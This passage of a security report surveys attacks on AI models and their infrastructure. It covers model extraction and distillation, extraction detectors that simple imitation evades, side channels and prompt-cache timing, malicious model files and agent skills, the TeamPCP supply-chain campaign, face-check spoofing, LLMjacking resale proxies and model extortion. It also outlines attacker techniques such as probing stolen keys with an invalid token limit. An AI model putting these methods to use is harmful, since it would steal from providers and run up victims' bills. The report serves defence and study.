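
The hidden dimension gives a competitor a hint of a model's total size. The matrix is of limited use because an attacker recovers it only up to an unknown h-by-h transformation. A model could transform its hidden state, undo the change in the last layer and return exactly the same scores. The last layer also holds only a small share of a model's weights, about 131 million (2 percent) in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and about 0.4 percent in the 65-billion-parameter version. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach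 the one below it.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One way is to disallow queries that both set a token's bias and return log-probabilities, since an attacker who has both pays about a tenth as much. Withholding log-probabilities alone would not have been enough, because an attacker can work out a token's score in a few queries by raising its bias until the model just starts to choose it. Removing the bias option would stop these attacks, but honest customers would lose it too.

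### Weights, behaviour and training data

A headline about a "stolen" model could mean that someone recovered its weights, copied its behaviour or learned something about its training data. With the spam filter, an attacker might recover the weight of 2.3 for "prize", build another filter that blocks much the same mail, or learn that a particular email was among the training examples. An attacker can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training program that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. An attacker can recover all the resulting model's weights in a few queries but learn nothing about the data from them.

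Parameter recovery, the exact recovery of a network's weights, has advanced a long way on small networks. The state of the art is *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, in which Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered trained networks from labels alone. Each neuron in these networks outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The boundary between two labels is therefore made of flat pieces, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who finds many bends caused by the same neuron can work out its weights, but not whether all their signs are reversed. An earlier method determined the signs by following the boundary from each of 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron, but its inventors had tested it on trained models only with information from inside the network. Ito and colleagues instead compare angles that the attacker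 has already measured, which takes about 50 bends and usually no further queries.

The attack copied networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on small images of digits or clothes. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs, but this doesn't measure how often they agree on real images. If the networks took full 28-by-28-pixel images, each had about 14,000 weights. A model with hundreds of billions of weights has more than ten million times as many. The attacker must also know the network's layout and be able to send any numbers as input. A language model accepts only tokens and has components that the method cannot handle.

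*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover attention, a central component of language models, but in a simplified setting that, by its own account, has no immediate implications. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that much of what lies below the last layer cannot be recovered from outputs. In a toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output, because no input used them. The toy model was built to have many such weights, and a real model may have fewer. An attacker might not need these weights, since a copy without them would behave the same.

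An attacker can avoid these obstacles by collecting a model's answers and training another model to copy its behaviour. This doesn't require scores, weights or even knowing the original's size. The technique is a standard one called distillation, and it becomes extraction when the model's owner has not agreed to it. Rival companies have commercial reasons to try it. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction methods, each using 1,000 queries to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the answers of a 70-billion-parameter one.

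A student trained on the teacher's full answers averaged 61.10 percent on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and one trained on only the short final answers averaged 61.05 percent. But the second student's text was much less like the teacher's. On a scale where 1 means identical text and about 0 means unrelated text, the first student scored 0.337 and the second 0.073. The second may be good enough for an attacker who wants a capable model, but an attacker who wants to predict the teacher's output needs the first.

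The student was already a finished chat model, so its score reflects both its earlier training and its training on the teacher's outputs. More queries did not reliably help. At 10,000 queries, the student trained on full answers was about as accurate as before, but its writing had become more repetitive and less like the teacher's. Two of the more elaborate training methods did worse than simple imitation. Anyone can run behavioural copying against current models, but training a small student on a thousand answers does not reproduce a leading model.

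Kiribuchi and colleagues name six kinds of attack on training data, which they list separately from model extraction. They include membership inference, as with the email above, and data extraction, which gets the model to output the records themselves. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, also treat the two separately, but point out that a stolen model can make attacks on its training data easier.

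Tramèr and colleagues showed that copying a model first can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to reconstruct its training data. They tested a small face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. An existing attack needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, so it would have needed about 800,000 for all 40. They instead copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed all the faces from the copy, without querying the service again. Some kinds of model store training examples among their parameters, so anyone who extracts such a model gets those examples without having to reconstruct them.

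For language models, the risk depends on what a particular model has memorised. An attacker needs only text outputs to attempt data extraction, so can try it on a model of any size. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists leakage of data from language models as a technique. How much a given model leaks has to be measured on that model, because it can't be inferred from the results on faces or on the tiny networks of Ito and colleagues.

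### Can a provider spot the copying?

A single extraction query usually looks like any other customer's question, so providers look for patterns across many queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that examines 1,500 queries at a time. It turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the batch with past traffic from normal customers. It adds the average similarity within the batch to the average similarity within the past traffic, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. The result is close to zero if the batch resembles normal traffic. The provider can set the alarm threshold using only traffic it considers normal.

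The detector raised a false alarm on 0.3 percent of normal batches and caught every batch that consisted entirely of attack queries. PRADA, a 2019 detector adapted for comparison, raised false alarms on 7.3 percent and caught 77.8 percent. The new detector caught fewer batches when attack queries were mixed with normal ones. It caught 93.7 percent when attack queries made up a tenth of the batch and 59 percent when they made up a twentieth, or 75 queries. These are averages over 14 pairings of attack and normal traffic, some much easier than others, so an attacker with well-chosen queries could escape more often. At a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent, a service that handles 150 million queries a day would get about 300 false alarms daily, and each would point to a batch rather than to a customer.

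The 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes the same detector. The detector detected an attack that generates its own questions from templates and follow-ups, but mostly failed to distinguish normal traffic from an attack that draws its questions from public collections of chats and test problems. The latter attack is the simple imitation that scored 61.10 percent, among the best results in the comparison, so an attacker can avoid this detector without getting a worse copy.

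A provider can also alter its answers to make them less useful for training, or hide a statistical mark in them that should reappear in any student model trained on them. In the benchmark, one kind of alteration hurt the template attack but had little effect on simple imitation, and another hurt most attacks slightly. The hidden marks often failed to show up in the student. To be sure of removing a mark, an attacker can translate the answers into French and back before training, but this damages the student. In one case it cut the student's accuracy from 58 to 49 percent and its similarity to the teacher from 0.377 to 0.088.

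## What do shared machines and borrowed components expose?

A customer who only sends queries can learn only what the model's answers reveal. The machine running the model holds far more, including the weights, other customers' prompts and often the keys to the owner's other accounts. An attacker can reach all this without finding any flaw in the model. One way is to get onto the same hardware, which researchers have mostly demonstrated in their own tests. Another is to tamper with software or files that the owner gets from others, which criminals did on a large scale in 2026.

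### Renting the machine next door

Cloud providers divide one computer among several tenants by running virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. To spy on a particular tenant, an attacker first has to get a virtual machine on the same hardware. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, tested how hard this was for an ordinary customer of Amazon's cloud. They rented 1,785 virtual machines and found that these shared hardware with 141 of 1,686 target web servers, or 8.4 percent. They did better by renting just after a target started up, because Amazon tended to place machines started at about the same time close together. This put them on the target's hardware about 40 percent of the time, for a few dollars.

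Once there, they could measure how heavily the neighbour was using the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that both tenants shared. From this they could estimate how many visitors a website was getting. On similar machines in their laboratory, they could also detect the timing of keystrokes, which helps in guessing passwords. They could not read the neighbour's files. They preferred to fix the problem by letting customers pay for a machine to themselves, which the large providers now offer. A company training a large model usually rents whole machines anyway, so the risk falls mainly on smaller customers.

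Graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic for AI, had a more direct leak. Each has a small working memory for the numbers that a program is about to use. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found that some processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear this memory between programs. An attacker who could run a program on the same processor could read what the previous program had left there. On one AMD card, a 7-billion-parameter language model leaked about 181 megabytes while producing a single answer, and the researchers reconstructed the answer almost word for word. The leaked data included the hidden state, the g in z = Wg. Because the model was public, an attacker would already have W and could compute z.

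The fix is to clear the memory between programs, and several manufacturers released or promised updates that do so. Nvidia's processors, which most AI clouds rent out, did not have the flaw, so the finding mattered more for phones, laptops and shared workstations than for large hosted models.

Many AI services run each customer's work in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs. Containers on one machine share an operating system, so they are less isolated from each other than virtual machines are. Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives containers access to the graphics processor. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed that a helper program in the toolkit, which runs with full control of the machine, accepted a setting from inside the container without checking it. A customer allowed to run a container could use this flaw to take over the machine, then read or change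 every other customer's data and models on it. Wiz did this with a three-line container description, and estimated that 37 percent of cloud environments had a vulnerable version of the toolkit. Nvidia fixed the flaw in an update. Wiz also advised providers not to rely on containers alone to keep customers apart.

An attacker may not need to run a program on the machine. Many language-model services store their work on the start of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, so the answer arrives sooner. If customers share this cache, a fast answer suggests that somebody else recently sent the same text. Suppose a clinic's letters all start with the same page of text followed by a diagnosis. An attacker who knows the page could send it with each of 50 diagnoses and see which gets the fastest answer. The guess has to match from the first word. Repeating the test proves little,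 because the attacker's own prompt enters the cache the first time. Confirming a guess this way is much easier than discovering unknown text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers by sending prompts from one account and timing the responses to matching prompts from another. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which, including OpenAI, shared the cache among all customers. After the researchers reported their findings to the providers, at least five made changes, such as giving each organisation a separate cache. Separate caches reduce the provider's savings, since customers at different organisations who send the same text no longer share a cache.

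None of these four studies describes a real victim. The attacks on hardware and caches also reveal only what the neighbour happens to be doing, whereas escaping a container gives the attacker access to everything on the machine. An owner with limited time should probably address container escapes first.

### Hardware that locks out its own administrator

Confidential computing is meant to protect a tenant even if someone else controls the machine. The processor encrypts the tenant's memory with a key that never leaves the chip and decrypts it only inside the chip. An administrator who copies the memory gets unreadable data, and so does another tenant who has escaped from a container and taken over the host. Intel and AMD build this into server processors, and Nvidia has offered it on graphics processors since its H100.

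Encryption is of little use if the customer cannot tell whether it is on. When the protected machine starts, the processor therefore computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, a process called attestation. A company that wants to run its model on rented hardware can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one it expects before sending the key that decrypts the weights.

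In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed how someone with physical access could defeat the scheme. Their attack, *TEE.fail*, uses a device placed between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. They built the device for under $1,000. The memory encryption is deterministic, so the same value stored at the same address always encrypts to the same pattern. An observer can therefore tell when a value recurs, and over many operations these repetitions can reveal a secret key.

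The researchers recovered the keys that sign attestations on Intel machines and extracted secrets from AMD's version. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can produce a valid report for a machine that has no protection, so a customer who checked everything correctly would still send it the weights. The researchers also used forged reports to make unprotected work on Nvidia's graphics processors look protected. Battering RAM, a separate attack from the same year, used a device costing about $50 against an older type of memory.

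These attacks were demonstrated in laboratories, and they also require administrator control of the machine. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protection they promise. In the spammer's arithmetic, the hardware is a trivial part of C, and most of the expense is in getting into a guarded building or bribing a technician who works there. Confidential computing still protects against a curious administrator working remotely and a tenant who rents by the hour, but not reliably against the provider itself or a government that can enter its data centre.

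It also does not protect against the software that the customer chooses to run. Attestation can confirm that the expected program has loaded, but if that program includes a library that steals keys, the library runs inside the protected memory with the rest of the program.

### Model files that run code

Most organisations don't train a large model from scratch but download one from a public hub such as Hugging Face, where anybody can publish, and adapt it. For years the usual file format was Python's pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object instead of just the numbers. Those instructions can include arbitrary commands, so loading a malicious file can give an attacker control of the computer, even if nobody runs the model.

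In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that carried harmful code. At least one opened a connection that would let an outsider control the user's computer. The address it contacted belonged to a research network, so JFrog thought researchers might have uploaded the model. A year later ReversingLabs found two more models, packed in an unusual way that got them past the hub's scanner. By April 2025 another company, Protect AI, had scanned 1.41 million repositories on the hub and flagged unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models. That is nearly 4 percent, but a suspicious file is not necessarily malicious, and none of these figures shows how many people were harmed.

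A malicious file can also let one tenant attack others. In 2024 Wiz uploaded its own model to Hugging Face's hosting service, ran code on the service's machines when the service loaded the model, and then used weak settings to gain wider access. Before Hugging Face fixed the problem with Wiz's help, an attacker could have used one uploaded file to reach other customers' private models.

The best remedy is a file format that cannot contain commands, such as Hugging Face's safetensors, which holds only numbers and their labels. Many publishers now use it. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, began to block commands in pickle files by default in January 2025, though a researcher soon found a way around the same check in earlier versions. A safe format does not protect users if a dishonest publisher has trained the model itself to misbehave.

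Add-ons for AI agents are another kind of download that can be malicious. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an agent that can run programs and read files on its user's computer. They posed as useful skills but contained hidden commands. OpenClaw's public marketplace has since begun scanning every skill. Google found that attackers had not managed to break the core security of leading models and were instead targeting the software around them.

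### TeamPCP

The clearest example is TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP's attack spree slows, but threat escalates with ransomware pivot* (2026) traces the group back to break-ins on badly configured servers, where it stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Some of those servers ran Ray, which spreads machine-learning jobs over many computers. In 2026 the group moved on to attacking the free software packages that developers use to build most programs.

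Developers publish these packages in registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An automated pipeline usually downloads the packages a project needs, then tests and publishes the project. To do this, it has to hold passwords and keys, including the key for publishing new versions. TeamPCP hid code in one tool, waited for other projects' pipelines to run it, collected their keys and used some to alter the next tool.

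| Date in 2026 | What TeamPCP altered | What developers use it for |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Trivy | Finding security holes in software |
| 20–22 March | Assorted npm packages | Various; a self-copying program spread between them |
| 23 March | Tools from Checkmarx | Checking code for security flaws |
| 24 March | LiteLLM | Connecting programs to more than 100 language models |
| 27 March | Telnyx | Adding telephone services to programs |
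| May | Packages from TanStack, Mistral AI, UiPath and others | Websites, language models, office automation |

The March attacks began with an incomplete repair at Aqua, the company behind Trivy. Someone had stolen one of Aqua's credentials in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials after disclosing the theft on 1 March, but not all at once, so the intruder could have used one that still worked to read the new ones, as the company explained in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a tracker kept by a researcher at Wiz, reports that the malicious code never entered Trivy's main body of code. The attacker attached a new version label to code stored elsewhere, and the pipeline built and released it without review.

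PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the altered Trivy exposed a publishing key, which the attacker used to release versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx that stole credentials. Datadog Security Labs stressed that these were the real projects, not imitations with similar names. A developer who checked the spelling would therefore still have installed them. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that the two LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes. A researcher alerted others after one of them caused serious problems on his computer.

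LiteLLM was a good target because a company that uses several AI providers can send all its requests through it, so it often has the keys to every one of those accounts. The computers that run it also tend to hold keys to the company's cloud storage and code. Google warned that an intruder might use a victim's own AI systems to search for sensitive information, but did not say that TeamPCP had done so. Most of the tools altered in March had nothing to do with AI, and the group seems to have wanted any software with access to valuable keys.

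According to Wiz research summarised by ramimac, the intruders first tested which stolen keys still worked. Within 24 hours they were listing the victim's users, computers, databases and storage, and then they copied code and data in bulk. In one case investigated by Kudelski Security, they searched all 29 regions of a victim's Amazon account and looked through 24 storage areas. They could have created hidden accounts for later use but did not.

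TeamPCP also passed access on to others, so the poisoned packages led to many separate crimes, some by people who had never touched the packages. It announced a partnership with Vect, a group that locks victims' files and demands payment, and Help Net Security reported one confirmed Vect attack that used credentials TeamPCP had stolen. Updates by Hartman (2026), an instructor at the SANS Institute, link the campaign to the theft of source code from Cisco and a breach of the European Commission's cloud account.

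The May attacks reached AI companies. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reports that the malware infected two OpenAI employees' computers and stole a small number of credentials from code repositories. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had obtained user data or intellectual property. But the repositories contained the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace the certificates and make its Mac users update their apps. TeamPCP also asked $25,000 for about 5 gigabytes of Mistral AI's source code and threatened to leak it. That month it claimed to have copied some 3,800 of GitHub's own repositories, after a GitHub developer installed a poisoned extension.

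TanStack called the method used against it sophisticated. The attacker took the publishing key from TanStack's own pipeline at the moment the pipeline created it, without stealing a password. The altered packages carried genuine certificates of origin because the proper pipeline had built them, much as a protected machine can pass attestation while running a malicious library. ramimac notes, however, that somebody had publicly described this weakness in November 2024. In Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026), the researcher Charlie Eriksen judges the group "not especially sophisticated" but quick to use other people's published techniques. This is more worrying for defenders than rare talent would be, because others can use the same techniques.

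TeamPCP encouraged them to. After the code of its self-copying program appeared online in May, it offered $1,000 to whoever could compromise the most popular packages with it. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia*, quotes the security firm Dataminr's view that the contest was a way to find recruits and buy access from them. (Krebs also credits the group with Shai-Hulud, the program that infected more than 180 npm packages in September 2025. Eriksen and ramimac both attribute that one to somebody else and say that TeamPCP copied it.)

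Estimates of the damage vary with what people count. Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, in August 2026 and estimated that the code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations. At the press conference, transcribed by ramimac (2026) in *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*, police put the theft at more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, and the cost of repairs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. ThePrint reports that US prosecutors also announced an indictment of one of the men. No court has yet tested these allegations. Krebs gives a higher figure, reporting that secrets were stolen from 2,500 organisations through LiteLLM. CloudSEK, which produced that number, cautions in *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) that it is a reconstruction of who was exposed. The malicious code did not necessarily run at all of those organisations.

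Some of the defences take little effort. The FBI's July alert, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), advises developers to wait before installing a new version of any package, for example for seven days. This delay would have kept out the March versions of LiteLLM, which the company says PyPI removed within an hour. Waiting works only if someone else inspects or installs the package sooner, and it also delays urgent security fixes. The FBI also recommends identifying the automated tools in a pipeline by a fingerprint of their contents instead of a version label, because anyone who takes over a project can move the label to different code.

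Attacks continued after the arrests. In September Google reported that UNC6780 was collecting credentials for AI tools and selling them to other criminals, and that its malware hid among the settings files of AI coding assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) adds that Google expected imitators. LiteLLM had already done much of what a compromised project should do. Its *v1.83.0* describes how LiteLLM stopped all releases for a week, brought in outside investigators and rebuilt its pipeline from scratch with short-lived credentials. An attacker still compromised its release pipeline again on 21 October, eight weeks after the arrests. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) told users that version 1.107.0 stole credentials and could load tools for controlling their machines remotely.

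## What do criminals, protesters and hobbyists gain by attacking models?

TeamPCP could sell stolen keys for AI services because other criminals knew how to make money from them. The buyers run expensive models on the victim's account and charge their own customers. Fraudsters make money more directly, by fooling models that decide who gets paid. Extortionists steal a model and threaten to publish it unless they are paid. People who attack models out of curiosity, in protest or for a political cause are harder to deter than attackers who want money, because much of what they gain isn't financial.

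### Fooling a face check

Many banks and public offices let people prove their identity on their phones. A model compares the user's face with a photograph on file or on an identity document. The user must also nod or blink for a "liveness" check, which is meant to stop people from passing by holding up a picture. Like the spam filter, the system either accepts or rejects, but accepting an impostor can give them access to thousands of dollars.

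Two people in Shanghai, surnamed Wu and Zhou, got past the facial recognition check on a government tax platform. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the group bought high-definition photographs and personal details on an online black market. They then animated the photographs so that each face nodded, blinked and opened its mouth, according to Biometric Update. AVID, a database of AI failures, classes the method as a camera hijack, in which the check receives a prepared video instead of the picture from the phone's camera. The pair posed as other people to set up a shell company and issue false invoices through the tax system.

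The pair did this for less than two years. Every account gives a figure of about $76 million or $77 million, but the accounts disagree about what it measures. South China Morning Post gives it as the value of the false invoices, Biometric Update as the pair's takings, and MITRE (2023) as losses. The value of the invoices seems the most likely. Businesses typically buy false invoices to reduce their tax bills, so they would pay the forger only a fraction of the amount printed on them, and the pair probably earned far less than $76 million.

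The sum is clearer in an American case. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Eric Jaklitsch filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefit in California between October 2020 and December 2021. The Daily Beast reports that he verified fake driving licences with ID.me, which checks identities for government agencies, while wearing a large, curly orange wig. Prosecutors said he obtained $900,000, or about $5,000 per claim. The face-matching model may not have made a mistake. If a licence showed Jaklitsch in the wig, the faces did match and the name was false. A court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison.

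The tools for a camera hijack have since become easy to get. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) describes a test in which staff of the biometrics company iProov passed a phone identity check under a false identity. They used widely available face-swap software and a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera. Nobody lost money in the test. The main remaining obstacles for a criminal would be getting the victim's personal details and avoiding arrest.

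### From an exposed key to a resale service

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials or exposed servers to run language models at someone else's expense. The cloud-security company Sysdig coined the word in *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), which describes an attack its researchers observed. The intruders broke into a computer running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a common toolkit for building websites, and found credentials for the owner's cloud account. They had a script that could test credentials at ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

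To test the account on Amazon's platform, the intruders asked a model for an answer of at most −1 tokens. The request was bound to fail, but the error showed whether the credentials could use the model. "Access denied" would have meant that they could not, while an error about the invalid number meant that they could. Because the test never ran the model, it added no charge that might have alerted the owner. The intruders also checked whether the account kept copies of prompts and answers.

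Their script referred to a reverse proxy, a program that sits between customers and the AI services. The proxy forwards each customer's prompt using one of the stolen keys and returns the answer. Customers never see the keys, so they can't take them, and the operator can replace any key that stops working.

Brucato calculated what a victim could lose in a day. Amazon's limit for the model in question, Anthropic's Claude 2, was 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, and 1,000 tokens cost $0.016 on average. In four regions, that makes

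500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080.

That figure is the most that the limits allowed, not an actual bill. Later in 2024 Sysdig raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day. CyberInsider reports that by then thieves had begun to switch on models that the victim had never activated. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* reproduces a log of actual use from one resale proxy, where seven of the models had processed about 1.5 billion tokens in total, worth some $18,000. The true value was higher, because the proxy priced every token as input, and output costs more.

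In 2026, Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, investigated several cases in finance, retail, technology and transport. Infosecurity Magazine quoted Google as finding fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves. The earlier figure of $46,000 was a ceiling at 2024 prices, so comparing it with the $100,000 actually charged doesn't give a growth rate. Companies that sell protection also mainly see the victims who call for help, so these cases are larger than typical ones.

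The thefts have become very fast. Business Standard describes a May 2026 case investigated by the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker with a long-lived access key tried to use the models in a cloud account and was refused. The attacker then obtained temporary credentials with wider permissions, completed the access requirements through the account's administration pages, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service's rate limits slowed them. The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, so CrowdStrike thought that many came from a reseller's customers. It did not say how much they cost.

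Some companies that run their own models leave them on the internet without a password, often on forgotten test servers. For *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) of Pillar Security set up honeypots, which are decoy servers that record whoever attacks them. They counted 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. One program can produce thousands of sessions, so this count doesn't tell us how many attackers there were, and none of the sessions had a real victim. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a separate operation looking for servers that connect models to files and databases, probably as a way into the companies behind them.

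Cohen and Fogel traced the rest of the business through three stages. Bots scanned the internet for open servers. Within two to eight hours of a public scan, computers tied to a website called silver.inc tested what each server could do. The website then sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price, and accepted PayPal.

Google found a similar division of labour among thieves of cloud accounts. One group breaks in, and another runs what Google calls an LLM Mixer, which pools stolen keys, meters their use and sells subscriptions. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that some intruders collected keys that developers had left in public GitHub code and tested them with requests too small to trigger an alert. Others set up a fake sign-up page that tricked visitors into pasting in a working access token, bypassing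 their passwords and second login step. Once inside an account, the intruders looked for more credentials, and one disguised a hidden account as an internal tool for reducing bills. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on an intruder who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to stay under the rate limits while watching the victim's billing page to see the damage.

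In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off until the intruders turned them on. A firm that has never used a language model can therefore get a bill for one if its cloud account can run one.

### What Jet Night earned and what its victim lost

Jet Night is an LLM Mixer that offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. Google's researchers estimate that a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One supplier that provided Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, and the victim owed nearly $1 million.

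That is about 17 calls a second and just under $2 a call. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, $2 buys 200,000 tokens, which is far more than a short question needs but not unusual for a program that sends a model a large body of code to work on. (The account in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* leaves open whether the whole bill arose in those eight hours. If it took longer, each call cost less.)

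Jet Night's number of subscribers is not public, but its price limits what it could have earned. Eight hours is one ninetieth of a 30-day month, so each subscriber paid about 67 cents for that time.

| Subscribers | Income per month | Income per eight hours | Calls per subscriber in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $6,000 | $67 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | $60,000 | $667 | 500 |
| 10,000 | $600,000 | $6,667 | 50 |

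If Jet Night had 1,000 subscribers, the victim lost about $1,500 for every dollar Jet Night took in. With 10,000 subscribers, the loss would still be about $150 for every dollar. If the bill had instead built up over a full month, payments from 1,000 subscribers would have covered 6 percent of it.

The attack is still profitable because the thieves don't pay the million-dollar bill. Suppose that Jet Night has 1,000 subscribers, buys a new key every day for $500, and spends $5,000 a month on servers and support. Its costs are $20,000 a month and its income is $60,000. The rule that p·G must exceed C + q·L doesn't include the victim's bill. An honest reseller who paid $2 a call would lose money on any subscriber who made more than 30 calls a month, and could not offer an unlimited plan to people who make 500 in a working day. A thief can offer one, and subscribers then have no reason to limit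 their use, so the victim's bill is much larger than the thief's income.

The thieves have trouble maintaining their supply of stolen access. Jet Night announced several outages on its Telegram channel, probably because victims had found the break-ins and cancelled the keys. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says that some sellers of stolen accounts replace any account the AI company blocks and offer discounts of up to 97 percent. At the largest discount, a $200 monthly subscription costs $6. However, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that the average price of a stolen AI account more than doubled in 2026. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google, told journalists that company accounts sell for much more than private ones, presumably because they can run up far larger bills before being cut off.

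Many of the customers are ordinary developers. Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found resale services advertised on Chinese marketplaces such as Taobao. These services attract people who want leading models cheaply or cannot buy them directly, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not officially offer their main models in mainland China. Some of the access on sale is stolen, but *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also describes farms that open accounts in bulk and traders who resell unused quotas. Customers can't easily tell which kind they are buying, and Unit 42 warns that some sellers substitute a worse model or search customers' prompts for secrets.

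### Limits that make a stolen key worth less

Unit 42 has handled a case about as large as Jet Night's, in which a reseller was using exposed credentials within minutes. It says victims are very unlikely to get their money back. But a stolen key that costs its owner a million dollars may earn a reseller only a few hundred, so even a modest obstacle can make a key not worth stealing.

The most effective obstacle is probably a spending limit that stops the service. The victim lost $1 million in eight hours, or $125,000 an hour. At that rate, a limit of $2,000 a day would have cut the thieves off after 58 seconds. If Jet Night had 1,000 subscribers, it would have earned about $1.35 in that time, which is hardly enough to justify the work of testing a key. An alert that leaves the service running is much weaker, because a person who took an hour to respond would find another $125,000 on the bill.

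Many providers set no limit by default, because customers do not want their own products to stop when demand jumps. An intruder with a privileged account can also remove the limit and turn off the alerts, so a limit is only reliable if the accounts that run models cannot change it. A limit also lets an attacker easily cause an outage by using up the day's allowance before the company's customers do. Separate limits for each product would keep the other products running.

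CrowdStrike thinks some attackers deliberately drive up a victim's bill to cause damage, which it calls "Cost Harvesting". It reports that this was the most common harmful effect it recorded over the past year. But Cohen and Fogel filed silver.inc, which was plainly a business, under the same technique in MITRE's catalogue. Resellers and saboteurs both run up the victim's bill, so the count is weak evidence of how many attackers wanted to hurt the victim.

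Credentials that expire quickly reduce the time a thief has to use or sell them. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Dan Moore of the identity-software company FusionAuth recommends using them instead of permanent keys and giving each program access only to the models it needs. Expiry alone isn't enough when resellers can start using a key within minutes. At Jet Night's rate, a key valid for one hour could still cost its owner $125,000. But quick expiry does stop thieves from using old keys they find in public code, and it undermines the trade in keys stockpiled through campaigns like TeamPCP's.

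Unit 42 also advises companies to make keys work only from their own network. A stolen key is then useless to a reseller's proxy on another network, although an intruder who controls one of the company's machines can still send requests from there. Companies that don't use AI can stop ordinary accounts from switching it on and treat any attempt to do so as a break-in. A company that runs its own model needs to put a password on it. Cohen and Fogel say this is enough to stop opportunistic resellers like silver.inc.

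Some resellers may leave a company alone if it logs its prompts, though the company then has to protect the logs. The operators of the proxy software that Brucato found said it would not use Amazon keys with prompt logging turned on, supposedly for privacy.

Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, points out in the same article that using 2 billion tokens a day will produce a visible spike, but lighter use may go unnoticed. Someone who steals $20 of computing a day for personal use could stay under every limit above. That costs the victim about $7,000 a year, which may be less than the cost of finding the thief.

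### Holding a model to ransom

To sell a stolen model, a criminal must find a buyer who can run it and is willing to handle stolen goods. Extortion doesn't require such a buyer, because the victim may pay to keep the model private.

Mandiant investigated several such cases in North America and Europe in the second quarter of 2026. In one, attackers took drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare organisation. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that they threatened to publish both. In another, attackers took source code, prompts, model scripts and "secrets" (usually passwords and keys) from a company that generates media with AI. Accounts of the two cases omit the ransom demanded and whether anyone paid.

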